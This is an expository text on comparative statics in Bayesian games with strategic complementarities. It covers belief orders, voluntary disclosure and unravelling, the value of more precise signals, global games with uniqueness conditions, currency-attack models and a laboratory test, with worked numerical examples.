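The belief theorem compares two games, one before a change in beliefs and one after. An alternative is to put the old and new versions of a player into a single game as two types and ask which takes the higher action. One can answer this for all supermodular games at once using the order of Kunimoto and Yamashita, which ranks one type above another only if the first is more optimistic at every level of belief.

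A type that is more optimistic about the state can still be less willing to invest if it expects the other player to be pessimistic. Let the state be 0 or 1, and let investing yield the state, plus 0.5 if the other player invests, minus 0.8. Staying out yields 0. A player who is certain that the state is 1 invests whatever the other player does, and a player who is certain that it is 0 stays out. Consider two types of the other player. The first assigns probability 0.5 to state 1 and is sure of facing a player who is certain of 1. It expects to gain $0.5+0.5-0.8=0.2$ by investing, so it invests. The second assigns a higher probability, 0.7, to state 1 but is sure of facing a player who is certain of 0. It expects to get $0.7-0.8=-0.1$ by investing, so it stays out. Neither type is higher than the other in Kunimoto and Yamashita's order.

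The proof that this condition is sufficient follows the iteration from below. In the first round all rivals take their lowest action, so a type's least best reply depends only on its belief about the state, and more optimistic types choose higher actions. In the second round the rivals' actions depend on their own beliefs about the state, so a type that expects more optimistic rivals expects higher actions. Each further round brings in one more level of belief. If one type is more optimistic than another at every level, it takes at least as high an action in every round, and so in the least equilibrium. Iterating from above gives the same result for the greatest equilibrium.

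To prove the converse, they need a game that detects a difference in optimism at any level. It extends the betting game in which a player's best choice is the probability they assign to an upper set $Y$. The player now chooses a number $\beta(Y)$ for every upper set in a countable list and receives

$$\sum_Y \mu(Y)\Big[\beta(Y)\,\mathbf 1_Y-\tfrac12\beta(Y)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1_Y$ is 1 if $Y$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and the weights $\mu(Y)$ are positive and sum to one. The unique best choice is to set each $\beta(Y)$ equal to the probability of $Y$.

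Having players report a probability distribution would be simpler, but probability distributions do not form a lattice, so the game would not be supermodular. Kunimoto and Yamashita therefore allow any $\beta$ that assigns a larger event at least as high a number. The join of two reports takes the larger number for each event, so it need not be a probability distribution. Consider again the two beliefs about a pair of rivals, "both high or both low" and "exactly one high", each with even odds. Their join assigns 0.5 to "the first is high", 0.5 to "the second is high", 0.5 to "both are high" and 1 to "at least one is high". Under a probability distribution, the last number would have to be $0.5+0.5-0.5=0.5$. Players never want to make such a report, but the set of actions must include it to be a complete lattice.

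With several players, each player also bets on the others' bets about the state, on their bets about those bets, and so on. Every type then has exactly one rationalizable action, which reveals its beliefs at all levels. One type's action is therefore higher than another's only if the first type is more optimistic at every level.

Kunimoto and Yamashita apply the order to trade between a seller and a buyer who disagree about an asset. Each decides whether to pay a cost $c$ to enter a market. If both enter, they trade at a price that neither knows in advance, and one side's gain is the other's loss. With a common prior, the probability of trade is zero, because the two expected gains, conditional on both entering, cannot both be positive. With different priors, each can expect to profit at the other's expense. A type is at least as willing to enter as another if it is more optimistic about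 its own gain, about the other trader's optimism, and so on. This effect appears only in the greatest equilibrium. Nobody enters in the least equilibrium, because a trader who enters alone loses $c$.

The order is demanding because it has to work in every supermodular game. In a particular game, types that the order leaves unranked may still behave in an ordered way. In the investment example, raising the second type's probability of state 1 from 0.7 to 0.9 would make it invest, even though it remains certain of facing a pessimist. Kunimoto and Yamashita leave open which order is right when the analyst has a particular game in mind.

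## How equilibria respond to disclosure and to better signals

Players can change one another's beliefs by revealing what they know. A firm that publishes audited costs, for example, may influence the prices its rivals set. The theorem on upward shifts in beliefs predicts which types will want to disclose. It does not cover the effects of more precise signals, which require a different method.

### Voluntary disclosure

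*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) adds a round of communication before a game with private information. Each player learns their type and then makes a public statement about it. The statements are certifiable, meaning that each one names a set of types and only a player whose type belongs to that set can make it, so players can be vague or silent but cannot lie. After hearing all the statements, the players choose their actions.

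Under some conditions every player reveals everything. The price game with profit $(p_i-c_i)(12-2p_i+p_j)$ illustrates why. Suppose everybody knows that firm 2's cost is 2, while firm 1's cost is 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and only firm 1 knows which. In equilibrium firm 2 charges

$$p_2=\frac{76+2\,\mathbb E[c_1]}{15},$$

where the expectation is firm 2's. Firm 1 earns more when firm 2 charges more, so it would like firm 2 to think its cost is high. If firm 1 stayed silent whatever its cost, firm 2 would charge 5.47. A firm 1 with cost 4 can raise this to 5.60 by proving its cost, so it does. Silence then implies a cost of 2 or 3, and firm 2 responds to it with a price of 5.40. Now a firm 1 with cost 3 gains by proving its cost, which raises firm 2's price to 5.47. After that, only a firm with cost 2 has any reason to stay silent, and its silence gives it away. Economists call this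 process unravelling.

The general argument uses the belief theorem. Let $S$ be a set of types of player $i$ who all make the same statement, and let $\bar t_i$ be the highest of them. If $\bar t_i$ proves its type, the other players' beliefs shift up from a distribution over $S$ to certainty of $\bar t_i$, so the greatest equilibrium of the game that follows rises. If player $i$ strictly gains from the rise in the others' actions, $\bar t_i$ prefers to reveal itself, so no two types can make the same statement in equilibrium.

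Van Zandt and Vives used this reasoning to extend the result to many players, actions with several dimensions and affiliated types. With three or more players and correlated types, a disclosure also affects what the listeners think about one another. A firm that learns of one rival's high cost expects its other rivals to have higher costs too. Affiliation ensures that all these inferences go in the same direction.

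Affiliation also keeps beliefs rising with type after statements have excluded some types. Stochastic dominance alone does not guarantee this. In the earlier three-type example without affiliation, the low type assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a low, middle and high rival, and the middle type assigns 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the rival proves that it is not high, the probability of a low rival becomes $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for the low type and $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$ for the middle type, so the middle type now expects a lower rival than the low type does.

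### What the unravelling argument assumes

The extended result still needs several assumptions:

- Each type can prove that it is at least as high as it is, at no cost.
- Players are sceptical. If someone makes a vague statement that they did not expect, they attribute it to the lowest type that could have made it.
- The players coordinate on the greatest equilibrium after every statement, or on the least equilibrium after every statement.
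- Each player strictly gains when the others act higher, and the others' actions do rise when they learn of a higher type.

If statements were not verifiable, a low-cost firm in the price game would claim to have high costs. Goltsman and Pavlov study two firms that compete in quantities and cannot verify each other's costs in *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly*. Direct talk between the firms transmits no information, but communication through a third party can.

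Full disclosure is an equilibrium when players are sceptical, meaning that they attribute a vague statement to the lowest type consistent with it. That type is no higher than the true one, so their actions are no higher than after full disclosure. When types have several dimensions, some are not comparable, so there may be no lowest type consistent with a statement.

Whether firms disclose also depends on which equilibrium they expect to follow. In the adoption game with a subsidy of $k=0.3$, the two extremal equilibria, in which everybody adopts or nobody does, exist whatever the firms know about each other. If the firms expect everybody to adopt after silence and nobody to adopt after any disclosure, a type H firm would lose 0.7 by revealing its type, so both firms stay silent.

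The same game shows why the last assumption is needed. If everybody adopts after every statement, no firm can gain by disclosing its type, so silence is again an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and for that it is enough that higher actions by others never hurt. The strict version of this condition is needed only to exclude the other equilibria.

When players are harmed by others' higher actions, they want to appear to have low types, so a sceptical opponent assumes the highest type consistent with a player's statement. Disclosure also unravels among firms that compete in quantities, starting with the firms with the lowest costs, because a firm earns more when its rivals think its costs are low and produce less in response.

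Disclosure may leave players worse off on average. In the original price game, each firm's cost is 2 or 4 and matches its rival's with probability 0.7. Expected profits are as follows.

| | Cost 2 | Cost 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms always stay silent | 23.73 | 13.06 | 18.40 |
| Both firms always disclose | 23.33 | 13.41 | 18.37 |

Before learning their costs, both firms would prefer a binding agreement not to disclose them. Without one, a firm that learns its costs are high can raise its profit from 13.06 to 13.38 by disclosing them while the other firm stays silent, so mutual silence is not an equilibrium. Darrough (1993) finds that incentives to disclose in a duopoly depend on whether firms compete in prices or quantities and whether their private information concerns cost or demand. A law requiring disclosure has no further effect on firms that would disclose anyway.

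### Disclosure without a common direction

In many games a player does not always want the others to act higher. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, give a more general account of when full disclosure is possible. Let $v_i(s_i\mid t_i)$ be the expected payoff of type $t_i$ when the others have revealed their types, wrongly believe that player $i$ is of type $s_i$, and act accordingly, while player $i$ best-responds to them. Type $t_i$ wants to masquerade as $s_i$ if

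$$v_i(s_i\mid t_i)>v_i(t_i\mid t_i).$$

A worst-case type of a set is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as. It generalises the lowest type in the unravelling argument. If the other players attribute a vague statement to a worst-case type, nobody gains by making it.

Hagenbach and colleagues prove that this condition is close to necessary. They consider equilibria in which players respond to any unexpected statement by becoming certain of one type, and play the same selected equilibrium whenever they are certain of the same types. Such an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when every set that a statement can certify has a worst-case type, and each type can make a statement that certifies a set in which it is a worst case. The first requirement is met if there are no cycles, such as two types that each want to pass for the other.

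In games with strategic complementarities, increasing differences can rule out such cycles even when externalities have no fixed sign. Suppose $v_i(s_i\mid t_i)$ has increasing differences, so that the gain from passing for a higher type does not fall with the true type. If there were a cycle in which $t^1$ wanted to masquerade as $t^2$, $t^2$ as $t^3$, and so on back to $t^1$, then adding up the gains would give

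$$\sum_k v_i(t^{k+1}\mid t^k)\;>\;\sum_k v_i(t^k\mid t^k).$$

But with increasing differences, the sum is largest when the highest true type is paired with the highest claimed type, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. The sum on the right has this pairing, so there can be no cycle.

To obtain increasing differences in $v_i$, Hagenbach and colleagues assume independent types, smooth payoffs, best replies in the interior of the action set, and complementary actions and types. They also need a player's payoff to have increasing differences in the player's own type and the others' actions, which the theory of monotone equilibria does not require. Under this condition, a higher type values an increase in the others' actions at least as much as a lower type does, though both may dislike it.

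In their example, each member of a team wants their action to be close to their own ideal and to the other members' actions. A member gains when a colleague's action moves towards their own and loses when it moves away, so the externality changes sign. If the members' ideal actions differ by fixed amounts, someone with a relatively low ideal only ever wants to seem lower than they are. The others should therefore attribute that person's vague statements to the highest possible type, and those of a member with a relatively high ideal to the lowest.

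### More precise signals

Disclosure of a high type raises everyone else's beliefs, but an improvement in the signals that players observe has mixed effects. Suppose two partners choose efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$ between 0 and 1. Their project has an unknown quality $\omega$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and partner $i$ receives

$$(\omega+a_j)\,a_i-a_i^2.$$

Player $i$'s best reply is $a_i=\tfrac12\mathbb E[\omega+a_j\mid s_i]$, where $s_i$ is a private signal, either good or bad. Each signal is correct with probability $q\ge\tfrac12$, and the two players' signals are independent given $\omega$.

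A partner with a good signal believes that $\omega=1$ with probability $q$, and one with a bad signal believes it with probability $1-q$. Raising $q$ moves these beliefs further apart. Each partner also thinks it more likely that the other received the same signal, because the signals agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. This is not an upward shift in beliefs, because a partner with a bad signal becomes more pessimistic.

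In equilibrium the partners choose $\tfrac12+d$ after a good signal and $\tfrac12-d$ after a bad one, where

$$d=\frac{x}{4-2x^2},\qquad x=2q-1.$$

| Accuracy $q$ | Effort after a bad signal | Effort after a good signal | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.357 | 0.643 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.206 | 0.794 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Part of this spread is a response to the partner, because a partner with good news expects the other to have good news too and to work hard. If partner 2 always chose 0.5, partner 1's effort would range only from 0.25 to 0.75, even with a perfect signal.

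Amir and Lazzati use the supermodular stochastic order to compare signals in general. Let $F(s,\omega)$ be the probability that the signal is at most $s$ and the state is at most $\omega$. When two signals have the same overall frequencies of signal values and states, the better one has an $F(s,\omega)$ at least as high at every point, so low values occur more often with low states and high values with high states. In the partnership, the probability of a bad signal together with $\omega=0$ is $q/2$, which rises with accuracy. Equivalently, the better signal gives every supermodular function $h(s,\omega)$ at least as high an expected value.

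Amir and Lazzati prove that a better signal makes a player's best reply more extreme in games where players' signals are independent given a common unknown state. The player's action falls for signals below a lower cut-off and rises for signals above an upper one. The result does not cover signals between the cut-offs, so it has no content in cases where the cut-offs lie at the ends of the signal range.

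They also prove that a player never loses from a better signal if the rivals don't know about it. Suppose the player kept the old strategy, which is increasing in the signal. The player's payoff, averaged over the rivals' signals, is then a supermodular function of the player's own signal and the state, because the rivals' strategies are also increasing and actions are complementary. A better signal therefore raises the expected payoff, and choosing a new best reply can only raise it further.

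### Buying information

When signals are for sale, players must choose how much precision to buy. Amir and Lazzati assume that rivals do not observe these purchases, so a player who buys a better signal does not change how the rivals act.

In the partnership, let partner 2's accuracy and strategy be fixed, with $x_2=2q_2-1$ and efforts $\tfrac12\pm d_2$. Compared with having no information, a signal of accuracy $q_1$ raises partner 1's expected payoff by

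$$x_1^2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac12x_2d_2\right)^2,\qquad x_1=2q_1-1.$$

This gain is convex in accuracy, so each further improvement is worth more than the last. If the price of information is proportional to $x_1$, partner 1 will buy either a perfect signal or none. A perfect signal costs $C$ and is worth 0.25 if the other partner is perfectly informed and 0.0625 if the other has no information. For any $C$ between these values, there is one equilibrium in which both buy perfect information and another in which neither buys any. At $C=0.1$, both partners prefer the first, in which each gets 0.4 after paying for the signal, compared with 0.25 in the second.

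Amir and Lazzati show that, in general, players choose only the highest or the lowest quality on offer if $F(s,\omega)$ is convex in the amount spent on the signal. For given spending by the others, a player's expected payoff is then convex in their own spending, so its maximum lies at an end of the range. Full information or complete ignorance can therefore arise from players' own choices, and some players may buy the best signal while others buy the worst. The result doesn't guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium, because with two players the choice between the extremes may have the structure of matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other and the other wants to differ.

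Convexity is a strong assumption because it requires increasing returns to spending on information, whereas many applications assume diminishing returns. For example, if the price of accuracy in the partnership rose with the cube of $x_1$, a partner could prefer an intermediate signal. But fixed costs and volume discounts make extreme choices more likely.

The partners' purchases are complements because information is worth more to one partner when the other has it. Vives and Vravosinos find the same in a duopoly with uncertain demand, where firms' purchases of precision are strategic complements if and only if the market game that follows is supermodular. If the market game has strategic substitutes, the purchases are substitutes too. When rivals can see how much information a player has bought, they may change their own strategies. Amir and Lazzati's method does not seem to extend to this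 case, and they describe a general treatment as an open question.

### When average actions change

Average effort in the partnership stays at 0.5 because best replies are linear. With other payoffs, it can rise or fall. Suppose partner $i$ receives $(\omega+X(a_j))a_i-a_i^2$, where $X$ is an increasing function that converts the other partner's effort into a benefit. The next table gives average effort in the greatest equilibrium for three choices of $X$.

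| Accuracy $q$ | $X(a)=a^2$ | $X(a)=a$ | $X(a)=\sqrt a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.5 | 0.655 |
| 0.75 | 0.306 | 0.5 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

When $X(a)=a^2$, more precise signals raise average effort because variation in a partner's effort raises the average benefit from that effort. The same variation lowers the average benefit when $X(a)=\sqrt a$.

Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022), in *Bayesian comparative statics*, turn this into a theorem about the whole distribution of equilibrium actions. They study games with complementary actions and types where each player's payoff is smooth and strictly concave in their own action. Write $m_i=\partial u_i/\partial a_i$ for the marginal payoff. When signals improve in the supermodular order, each player's actions become more dispersed, and

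- the average action does not fall if every $m_i$ is convex in each player's action and has increasing differences between that action and all the other variables;
- the average action does not rise if every $m_i$ is concave in each player's action and has decreasing differences between that action and all the other variables;
- the average action stays the same if both conditions hold, as they do with quadratic payoffs.

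The reason is easiest to see with one decision-maker. A better signal spreads out the beliefs the person may end up holding, but the average belief must still equal the prior. If the best action is a convex function of the belief, more dispersed beliefs raise the average action, and if it is concave, they lower it. Knowing only that the action rises with the belief is not enough to determine which way the average moves. The conditions on $m_i$ imply the required curvature, so it can be established without first solving for the best action.

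In one application, an investor divides wealth between cash and stocks and receives news about how volatile stocks will be. More precise news raises the average share in stocks if the investor is prudent in a technical sense that concerns how quickly risk aversion changes with wealth.

With several players, an improvement in one player's signal also spreads out the actions of the others. Suppose both partners with $X(a)=a$ start with accuracy 0.6, and partner 1's rises to 0.9. Partner 2's two effort levels move from 0.449 and 0.551 to 0.434 and 0.566 because partner 2's signal, though no more accurate than before, now better predicts what partner 1 will do. Partner 2 must know about the improvement to respond to it, so Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno assume that signal qualities are common knowledge, unlike in Amir and Lazzati's model.

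Better signals can also change the number of equilibria, so the theorem compares sets of monotone equilibria instead of following one equilibrium from the old game to the new. For each monotone equilibrium under the worse signals, there is one under the better signals with more dispersed actions, and for each one under the better signals, there is one under the worse signals with less dispersed actions. In particular, the result applies to the greatest and least equilibria. The order on signals cannot be weakened, because if one set of signals does not dominate another, each class contains a game where the conclusion fails.

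The theorem can also be used to work out how much an outsider should reveal. Suppose the outsider wants to maximise total effort and chooses the accuracy of the partners' signals before the project's quality is known. They should choose perfect signals if $X(a)=a^2$ and uninformative ones if $X(a)=\sqrt a$. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno extend this to a sender with more general preferences over actions and the state. If the sender likes dispersed actions and likes high actions to coincide with high states, and the average action moves in the sender's favour, then full disclosure is best among signals that are independent given the state and in which higher signals are better news. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, instead fix the set of available signals and vary the sender's preferences. They identify a sense in which the sender's payoff becomes more convex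 in the receiver's belief, and show that it characterises when the sender will choose a signal no less informative than before.

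## When the equilibrium is unique: thresholds and global games

Every equilibrium of a monotone supermodular game lies between the greatest and the least, so the game has a single equilibrium exactly when those two coincide. Iterated elimination of dominated strategies then leads to that equilibrium, so players can work out what the others will do without guessing which equilibrium the others expect. Comparative statics are also sharper, because a change that raises the greatest and least equilibria raises the only equilibrium.

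Strong complementarities tend to produce several equilibria. But private information can weaken the complementarities enough that a game with several equilibria under complete information has only one.

### Global games

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993 to study this effect. A global game is a Bayesian game in which payoffs depend on an underlying state and each player's type is a noisy signal of that state. Carlsson and van Damme considered two players with two actions each, and assumed that each action is strictly dominant in some possible states. They proved that when the noise is small enough, iterated elimination of dominated strategies selects one equilibrium, which is the risk-dominant one in states where the game without noise has two equilibria. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally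 likely to choose either action.

For example, suppose a firm gets 1 from adopting a technology if its rival also adopts, and adoption costs $c$. If both firms know that $c$ is between 0 and 1, both adopting is an equilibrium and so is neither adopting. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to adopt or not expects a benefit of 0.5, so adoption is risk-dominant when $c$ is below 0.5.

Carlsson and van Damme did not use the theory of supermodular games, but Vives points out that a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria always has strategic complementarities. Vives and Vravosinos show in their survey that most later global games are monotone supermodular. The greatest and least equilibria of such games are in monotone strategies. With only two actions, these are threshold strategies, in which a player takes the low action up to some type and the high action above it.

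Economists usually solve a global game in three steps. They eliminate dominated strategies round by round to find the highest and lowest surviving thresholds, show that non-threshold strategies can be ignored, and look for conditions under which the two thresholds coincide. For a monotone supermodular game, the general theory supplies the first two steps, so only the third remains.

### Adoption with correlated costs

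Vives carries out that last step for a large population of players who decide whether to adopt a technology. A player who adopts gets $b$ times the share of the population that adopts, minus a private cost $c_i$. Costs are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and any two players' costs have correlation $r$, where $0\le r<1$. A lower cost makes adoption more attractive, so players with lower costs have higher types. Actions are complementary, and normal types with non-negative correlation are affiliated, so the game is monotone supermodular.

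A player with cost $c_i$ believes that another player's cost is normal with mean $rc_i+(1-r)m$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Suppose all the others adopt when their costs are at most $x$. The player then expects a share

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-rc_i-(1-r)m}{s\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

to adopt, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In equilibrium, a player whose own cost is exactly $x$ must be indifferent. Setting $c_i=x$ and simplifying gives

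$$x=b\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+r}}\;\frac{x-m}{s}\right).$$

The left side has slope 1 in $x$. The normal density is never above $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the slope of the right side is at most

$$K=\frac{b}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+r}}.$$

If $K<1$, the two sides can be equal only once, so there is one threshold and one equilibrium. Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, derived the same condition in a closely related model. The condition also explains earlier findings, such as a textbook example they cite by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, in which a public-good game has two pure-strategy equilibria under common knowledge but only one under private information if the density of types is low enough everywhere.

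The next table gives the equilibrium thresholds for $b=1$ and $s=0.2$.

| Correlation $r$ | $K$ | Thresholds if $m=0.5$ | Thresholds if $m=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0.01, 0.50, 0.99 | 0.001, 0.71, 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

At $r=0.5$ and $m=0.5$, the three equilibria have average adoption rates of 5%, 50% and 95%. But a value of $K$ above 1 does not guarantee several equilibria. At $r=0.5$, they exist only if $m$ is between about 0.482 and 0.518. Outside that range, average costs are so high or so low that only one threshold is possible.

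When $r=0.8$ and $m=0.6$, elimination starts from the fact that a player with a cost above 1 stays out even if everybody else adopts, and one with a cost below 0 adopts even if nobody else does. Once players take this into account, those with costs above 0.904 stay out and those with costs below 0.071 adopt. The next two rounds narrow the undecided range to between 0.117 and 0.834, and then to between 0.151 and 0.778. Further rounds shrink it towards a single point, 0.321.

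### Why dispersion and correlation both help

A player at the threshold has to estimate how many others have costs below it. There can be several equilibria only if this estimate changes a lot when the threshold moves. Suppose $m=0.5$, $s=0.2$ and costs are independent. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the threshold player's cost by 0.1, but it also raises the expected share of adopters from 50% to 69%, which raises the benefit by 0.19. The threshold player at 0.6 therefore strictly prefers to adopt, and the threshold can keep rising until it reaches 0.99.

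If costs are more widely dispersed, with $s=0.5$, fewer people have costs between 0.5 and 0.6, so moving the threshold changes fewer people's behaviour. The expected share rises only to 58%, and the benefit no longer increases as much as the cost.

Correlation has a similar effect for a different reason. With $s=0.2$ and $r=0.8$, a player whose cost is 0.6 expects the others' costs to average 0.58 and about 57% of them to be below 0.6. A higher correlation also makes the player's estimate of the others' costs more precise, which by itself would make the expected share more sensitive to the threshold. But as $r$ approaches 1, the gap between the threshold and the others' expected cost shrinks faster than the standard deviation of that estimate, so the expected share approaches one half.

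In both cases, a player at the threshold is very uncertain about what the others will do and expects about half of them to adopt, regardless of where the threshold is. According to Vives, this explains why uniqueness sometimes requires more noise and sometimes less. A more dispersed prior and a closer link between each player's cost and the others' costs also favor uniqueness.

As $r$ approaches 1, the equilibrium threshold approaches $b/2$, whatever the mean cost. In the limit, players choose the risk-dominant action, as in Carlsson and van Damme's theorem. At $r=1$, each player's cost reveals everyone else's, and both actions are again possible in equilibrium at any cost between 0 and $b$. A very small amount of private information can therefore eliminate all but one equilibrium.

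David Frankel, Morris and Ady Pauzner extended Carlsson and van Damme's result to games with many players and many actions. As noise vanishes, a single strategy profile survives elimination, but Vives and Vravosinos note that the surviving profile may depend on fine details of the noise. When it does, an analyst who does not know the noise distribution cannot use the method to choose among the equilibria of the original game. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner also give conditions on payoffs under which the same profile survives whatever the noise distribution.

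### Public information

The mean cost $m$ is common knowledge, like the content of a public announcement. Take $r=0.8$ and suppose $m$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the others kept their threshold at 0.5, a player would lower their own only to about 0.48. In equilibrium, the threshold falls to about 0.32, a drop ten times as large, because each player knows that the others have heard the same bad news and will adopt less, and that they expect others to do so too. This is the multiplier from the section on comparative statics, and it is large here because the slope of the best reply is about 0.9.

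The effect grows as $K$ approaches 1, where multiple equilibria appear. At $r=0.5$, where $K$ is 1.15, a rise in $m$ from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the greatest threshold from 0.83 to 0.79 and the least from 0.17 to 0.15. The belief theorem predicts these falls, since players now expect the others to have higher costs. The middle threshold, which is unstable, rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If $m$ rises to 0.52, the upper two equilibria disappear. A population that had coordinated on the threshold of 0.83 would move to the remaining threshold of 0.13, although average costs rose by only 0.02.

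### Currency attacks

Global games became popular largely through models of speculative attacks. A central bank that fixes its exchange rate may give up if enough traders sell the currency, so selling becomes more profitable when others sell. Maurice Obstfeld showed in 1996 that if traders know the state of the economy, then in a middle range of states an attack succeeds if everybody expects it and does not happen if nobody does. In 1998, Morris and Hyun Song Shin replaced this common knowledge with private signals.

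Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, set out a simple version before testing it in the laboratory. A higher state $\theta$ means a stronger economy. A trader pays $T$ to attack and receives $R(\theta)$ if the share of traders who attack is above a hurdle $a(\theta)$. The hurdle rises with $\theta$ and the reward falls. As the noise in private signals vanishes, the unique threshold approaches the solution of

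$$\big(1-a(\theta)\big)R(\theta)=T.$$

A trader at the threshold knows the state almost exactly but has no information about how their signal ranks among the others. The trader therefore considers every share of attackers between 0 and 1 equally likely, a belief called Laplacian, and expects the attack to succeed with probability $1-a(\theta)$. If $a(\theta)=\theta$, the reward is 1 and $T$ is 0.4, the peg falls in all states below 0.6. In states below 0 it would have fallen without any attack, but between 0 and 0.6 it falls only because traders attack. Economists use the same reasoning in models of bank runs to separate insolvent banks from solvent ones that fail because depositors run.

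Public signals can bring back multiple equilibria. Morris and Shin, and separately Christian Hellwig, found that uniqueness requires private signals to be precise enough relative to public ones. To see how this condition arises, keep $a(\theta)=\theta$ and a reward of 1, and let traders see a public signal $z$ with precision $\alpha$ and private signals with precision $\beta$, where precision is one over the variance and all errors are normal. If the peg falls in states up to $\theta^*$, the share of attackers at $\theta^*$ must equal $\theta^*$, and the trader with the threshold signal must assign probability $T$ to success. Combining these two requirements gives

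$$\alpha(\theta^*-z)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\Phi^{-1}(\theta^*)=\sqrt{\alpha+\beta}\;\Phi^{-1}(T).$$

The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ is at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$, so if $\alpha<\sqrt{2\pi\beta}$, the left side decreases in $\theta^*$ everywhere and there is exactly one solution. For example, if the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.2, this condition requires private signals to have a standard deviation below about 0.1.

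### Uniqueness in other games

Many games with private information lack the signal structure of a global game, for example because players disagree about how types are distributed. Laurent Mathevet proved a more general result in 2014, summarised by Vives and Vravosinos, that bounds the distance between any two rationalizable strategy profiles in a game with strategic complementarities. The bound depends on how strongly a player's beliefs about the state respond to a change in their type, and on the extent to which a player whose type rises expects the others' types to rise even more. The more sensitive players' beliefs are in these two ways, the less the complementarities affect their choices and the smaller the bound. In a global game the bound goes to zero as noise vanishes, which yields Carlsson and van Damme's uniqueness result as a special case. When the bound is small but positive,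 the game may have several equilibria, but they must be close together.

A different route to uniqueness puts conditions on payoffs and almost none on beliefs. Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, consider games with continuous actions in which payoffs are strongly concave in a player's own action. Let $\sigma_i>0$ be the smallest rate at which player $i$'s marginal payoff falls as $i$'s own action rises. Let $\tau_{ij}$ be the largest rate at which it changes with player $j$'s action. The cross-effect matrix $M$ has zeros on the diagonal and entries

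$$M_{ij}=\frac{\tau_{ij}}{\sigma_i}\qquad (i\ne j).$$

If the spectral radius of $M$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, the game has exactly one equilibrium. In a game with strategic complementarities, the greatest and least equilibria then coincide.

The proof shows that best replies bring strategies closer together. If player $j$'s strategy changes by at most $d_j$ at every type, the best reply of each type of player $i$ changes by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}d_j$. This bound holds whatever the player's beliefs, because averaging over rivals' types cannot increase it. When the spectral radius is below 1, one can assign the players positive weights so that the largest weighted difference between two strategy profiles falls to at most a fixed fraction $\alpha<1$ of its previous value whenever everyone best-responds. Best-responding leaves an equilibrium unchanged, so the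 difference between two distinct equilibria could not shrink, and there can be at most one equilibrium.

In the earlier price game, a firm's marginal profit falls by 4 per unit of its own price and rises by 1 per unit of its rival's. The off-diagonal entries of $M$ are therefore $1/4$, and its spectral radius is also $1/4$. Su and Xu assume a continuum of types, but the argument is the same with two. The search game with $\theta=0.9$ has three equilibria, so it cannot pass the test. It fails because a trader's best reply can have a slope of up to 1.35 in the others' effort.

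With two players, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{M_{12}M_{21}}$, so one player may respond strongly if the other responds weakly. In an example with $M_{12}=2$ and $M_{21}=0.4$, the spectral radius is about 0.89 and the equilibrium is unique. Takashi Ui's well-known alternative test does not apply to this game.

Su and Xu also bound how far the equilibrium can move when beliefs change. The bound is proportional to the Kantorovich distance between a type's old and new beliefs, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. It is also proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$, so small errors in estimated beliefs can shift the equilibrium more when players interact more strongly.

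This theorem cannot replace the global-games argument, because it does not cover two-action games, where best replies jump from one action to the other however weak the interaction. In the adoption game with correlated costs, variation in costs across players smooths out these jumps, so the condition for uniqueness must involve beliefs.

### Paying for uniqueness

Paying the players may make the equilibrium unique. Vives and Vravosinos describe how this works for a team whose members choose whether to exert effort. Suppose three identical firms with no private information decide whether to adopt a technology that costs 2.5, and each other adopter is worth 1 to a firm that adopts. If the government pays each firm 0.5 to adopt, everybody adopting becomes an equilibrium, but so is nobody adopting. To make everybody adopting the only equilibrium, the government can rank the firms and pay the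 first 2.5, the second 1.5 and the third 0.5, plus a tiny amount each. The first firm then adopts whatever the others do. The second adopts because it knows the first will, and the third adopts because it knows both the others will.

Uniqueness raises the total payment from 1.5 to 4.5, and identical firms receive different amounts. In 2023, Morris and colleagues found a related ranking condition for a designer who influences players through information and expects them to coordinate on the least equilibrium.

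### Thresholds in the laboratory

Heinemann and colleagues tested the currency-attack model with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each of 25 sessions, 15 participants chose between options A and B. Option A paid a sure amount $T$. Option B, which corresponds to attacking, paid $Y$ if at least $15(80-Y)/Z$ participants chose it, and nothing otherwise. The computer drew $Y$ at random between 10 and 90 for each decision, so a higher state makes an attack more attractive. Everyone saw $Y$ in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each participant saw only a private signal within 10 points of it. Participants made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and learned the results after every round. Halfway through each session, $T$ changed from 20 to 50 or from 50 to 20, and $Z$ stayed at either 60 or 100 throughout.

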